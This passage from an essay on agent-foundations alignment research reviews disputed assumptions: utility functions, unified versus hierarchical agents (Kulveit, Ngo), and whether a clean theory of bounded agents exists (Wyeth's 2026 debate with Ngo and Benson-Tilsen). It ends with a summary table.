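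Filan doubted that belief and desire are so alike, since looking at a picture of a cup should not satisfy a wish to hold a cup. Kulveit answered that the brain infers which muscle positions are likely, given that the hand will soon hold the cup. He compared the theory to quantum physics in the 1920s, when people had several formulations and didn't know which were equivalent. Even if the theory succeeds, its fixed predictions still specify what the agent works towards, so they do much of what a utility function does.

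The usual defence of utility functions is that agents without one are worse off. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a penny for each exchange and end up where she started, three pennies poorer. One commenter also defended utility maximisers as a good starting point for studying self-improving AI, because they may be close to stable when they modify themselves. Another thought that researchers overemphasise utility maximisation mainly because they have no good formal theory of goal-directed systems that assumes less. That would explain why even people who know the objections still assume it by default.

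### One unified agent

In the 2018 sequence, Demski and Garrabrant still assume that the agent they want to understand is a single unit. They know that a mind can contain conflicting parts, but they treat the conflict as a fault to prevent. Their advice on subsystem alignment is to build a system that doesn't work at cross purposes to itself.

Jan Kulveit thinks this leaves out something basic. His *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) is about systems with agents on at least two levels, a *superagent* composed of *subagents*, such as a company and its employees. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he counts a system as an agent if attributing beliefs and goals to it helps to predict it. If this helps with both the company and each employee, both levels contain agents. Kulveit considers the lack of a good mathematical theory of such systems a critical gap in AI alignment. After several failed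 drafts of an introduction, he explained the idea to Anthropic's model Claude and published the edited conversation.

A commenter asked if the important question was still whether the agents at the top have the right goals. The question is based on the assumption that those agents are in charge. Kulveit expects the first AI with human-level abilities to be composite in roughly the way a human mind is, and a larger agent, in his sense, isn't necessarily more powerful. For example, a company can shape what its employees want, but they can also use the company for their own ends.

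One defence of the unified agent is that groups of capable agents may come to behave like one. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, J defends Wentworth's view that a market resists anyone who tries to drain its resources but doesn't act like a single agent, because where it ends up can depend on the order of events. N replies that competent traders would avoid this dependence because it makes them miss certain gains.

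A small example shows both points. Two partners must agree on every change. One proposal would give the first partner 3 and take 1 from the second, and another would do the reverse. If they vote on the proposals separately, each vetoes the one that would hurt them. Nobody can exploit the pair, because neither ever accepts a loss, but they each miss a gain of 2. If they can make a binding deal to accept both proposals, they each get that gain and behave more like one agent with a single goal. The defence therefore works where subagents can bargain easily and trust each other to keep a deal. Evolved minds, companies and groups of AI systems may often fail to meet this condition.

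The AI researcher Richard Ngo has challenged the assumption more directly. Wyeth reports that Ngo, speaking at a conference, described an agent as a coalition of cooperating subagents, which it needs to be robust in domains where it has to invent new concepts. Ngo concluded that AIXI, which has no parts, is irrelevant to understanding agency. That conclusion seems too strong, since AIXI could still describe how a successful coalition behaves as a whole.

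Kulveit makes the more modest claim that researchers lack a theory, and his critics mostly dispute how to find one. One reviewer agreed that it matters when a system of agents counts as a single agent, but wasn't fully convinced that levels are the right way to approach it. Another reader noted that people who study economies, nations and minds use mathematics for parts of the system but seldom for the whole. This reader worried that the culture of AI alignment is too biased towards formal methods. The same objection applies to the last surviving assumption.

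### One clean theory of agents

Demski and Garrabrant were willing to study models that nobody could run because they assumed that a theory of ideal agents would be a step towards understanding real ones. Researchers still commonly expect a general theory. LessWrong's index page *Agent foundations* begins by saying that there are fundamental confusions about intelligent agents, and that some people think AI alignment requires resolving them. Wentworth has described his plan as working out the whole core of the theory before putting it into practice.

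On 17 February 2026 Cole Wyeth questioned this expectation. In *We are confused about agency*, he argued that the title, a common phrase among agent-foundations researchers, had become a sign of membership in the group. People usually use it to argue for delaying advanced AI until certain mathematics is done. Wyeth asked who "we" are. If the word means everyone, the speaker ought to know much of what economists, statisticians and computer scientists have worked out, but he thought his community tended to value cleverness over scholarship.

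He thought it about 65 per cent likely that "confused" is simply the wrong word. In his view, these fields already share powerful concepts, such as probability, and agency resembles life. Living things share principles such as evolution and thermodynamic limits, but they also use many different mechanisms that no single equation describes. He advised researchers to name the specific things they don't understand, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it. He made an exception for Kosoy and Appel, who seem to be working on the whole problem, because they are very good at it.

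Ngo replied that Wyeth had misdescribed the claim. In Ngo's view, the field does have a paradigm, expected utility maximisation, but its anomalies and limitations suggest that a much better one can be found. Ngo argued that researchers should investigate the clearest anomalies. He compared their situation to that of physicists who were confused about space and time, who needed Einstein's new theory and would have gained little from concentrating on practical problems.

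Wyeth answered that expected utility works quite well for ideal agents, and that he doesn't expect a very clean theory of *bounded* agents, those with limited time and memory. Different theories may suit different aspects of them. He also thought Einstein was an unusual case, and that making AI safe is more like landing on the moon, where engineers had a definite goal and overcame one barrier after another. Ngo accepted that his argument depends on there being a clean theory of bounded agents to find, and their real disagreement is over whether there is one.

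Another commenter said that flaws in a paradigm usually suggest there is a better one to find, and that newer theories contain older ones as special cases in other fields as well as physics. The commenter's example was that a full theory of bounded agents should become the theory of ideal agents as the bound grows. Wyeth answered that this doesn't prove that a clean theory of bounded agents exists, and the commenter replied that it wasn't meant to. The condition leaves much open because very different bounded agents can approach the same ideal. One chess program might examine every line of play to a certain depth, while another might sample games at random and concentrate on the promising moves. With unlimited time, both could play perfectly. With one second per move, they make different mistakes for different reasons, which can't be explained by the perfect play they share in the limit.

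The commenter also objected to the comparison with the moon landing. Engineers can trade cost against safety once they understand the principles, and the commenter thought AI safety had only reached the stage of the first rocket equation. Another reader wanted the clarity of a nuclear engineer, who can predict a power plant's output and radiation and prepare for its likely failures. Wyeth didn't object to this aim, but he didn't think "confused about agency" described it precisely.

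Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work on alignment, used Wyeth's own analogy to argue against him. Biologists before Darwin also had a large body of shared knowledge, and even a biologist in 1900 knew nothing about the networks by which genes regulate one another. People who lack a fundamental concept may not notice it is missing. He added that a complicated thing can still have a deep explanation. A laptop's operating system has to handle a keyboard, a screen and a network, but someone who knows its design understands it far better than someone who has only the machine code.

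Benson-Tilsen and Wyeth also disagreed about what to study. Benson-Tilsen argued that a mind that can modify itself may discard almost any feature, so nobody can rely on one such as trustworthiness without knowing which parts of a mind last. Wyeth thought it was a strategic mistake to study what a mind is in order to understand trust. He suspected that people could build a self-improving AI with very little theory, as current machine learning may be doing, and that even a machine designed from theory could become hard to understand as it learned. He thought it was both true and more useful to say "We are confused about AI alignment."

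Another commenter asked which of about twenty things are agents. Wyeth counted a dog, an ant swarm, Amazon and AIXI, but not evolution. He found it sometimes useful to think of the United Kingdom as an agent. He thinks of agents as a loose cluster of things that learn and plan, and doubts that AI safety needs a sharp definition. The commenter replied that intuitions like these are hard to make rigorous, and that giving up rigour is a serious loss in this field.

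Neither side has decisive evidence. Wyeth's scepticism fits the results so far, since reflective AIXI gave a clean account of ideal agents that can model one another, while logical induction is still far too slow to use. But twenty years without finding a theory is weak evidence that none exists, particularly with so few people looking. Wyeth also rejects only half of the original assumption. He still studies ideal agents, but doubts that a clean theory of real ones will follow.

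### Overlooked, or examined and kept

Demski provides the best evidence that researchers can hold an assumption without examining it. He could not recall anyone setting out and defending reductive utility in writing, though another alignment researcher had said something close to it around 2019. Ben Pace, who reviewed Demski's post for a LessWrong vote, wrote that he had held the view himself and felt dread as he read the case against it. By contrast, Garrabrant named free choice as an assumption and gave his reasons for keeping it.

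| Assumption | Where it appears | Challengers | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of inputs | UDT's equation, as Yudkowsky wrote it in 2014 | Yudkowsky; Kosoy and Appel | Dai saw no need to question it; later theories weaken it, but agents' programs still have it |
| Free choice among options | *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* | Shah; later Garrabrant himself | Examined and kept, with no full replacement |
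| Utility function | UDT's equation; reductive utility | Demski; Garrabrant | Many held the reductive version unexamined until 2020; utility functions are now disputed but still the default |
| One unified agent | "Embedded Agency" | Kulveit; Ngo | Researchers examined unity as a goal, but seldom as a model; no formal theory has replaced it |
| One clean theory, starting from ideal agents | *Agent foundations*; Wentworth's plan | Wyeth, for bounded agents only | Openly disputed since 2026 |
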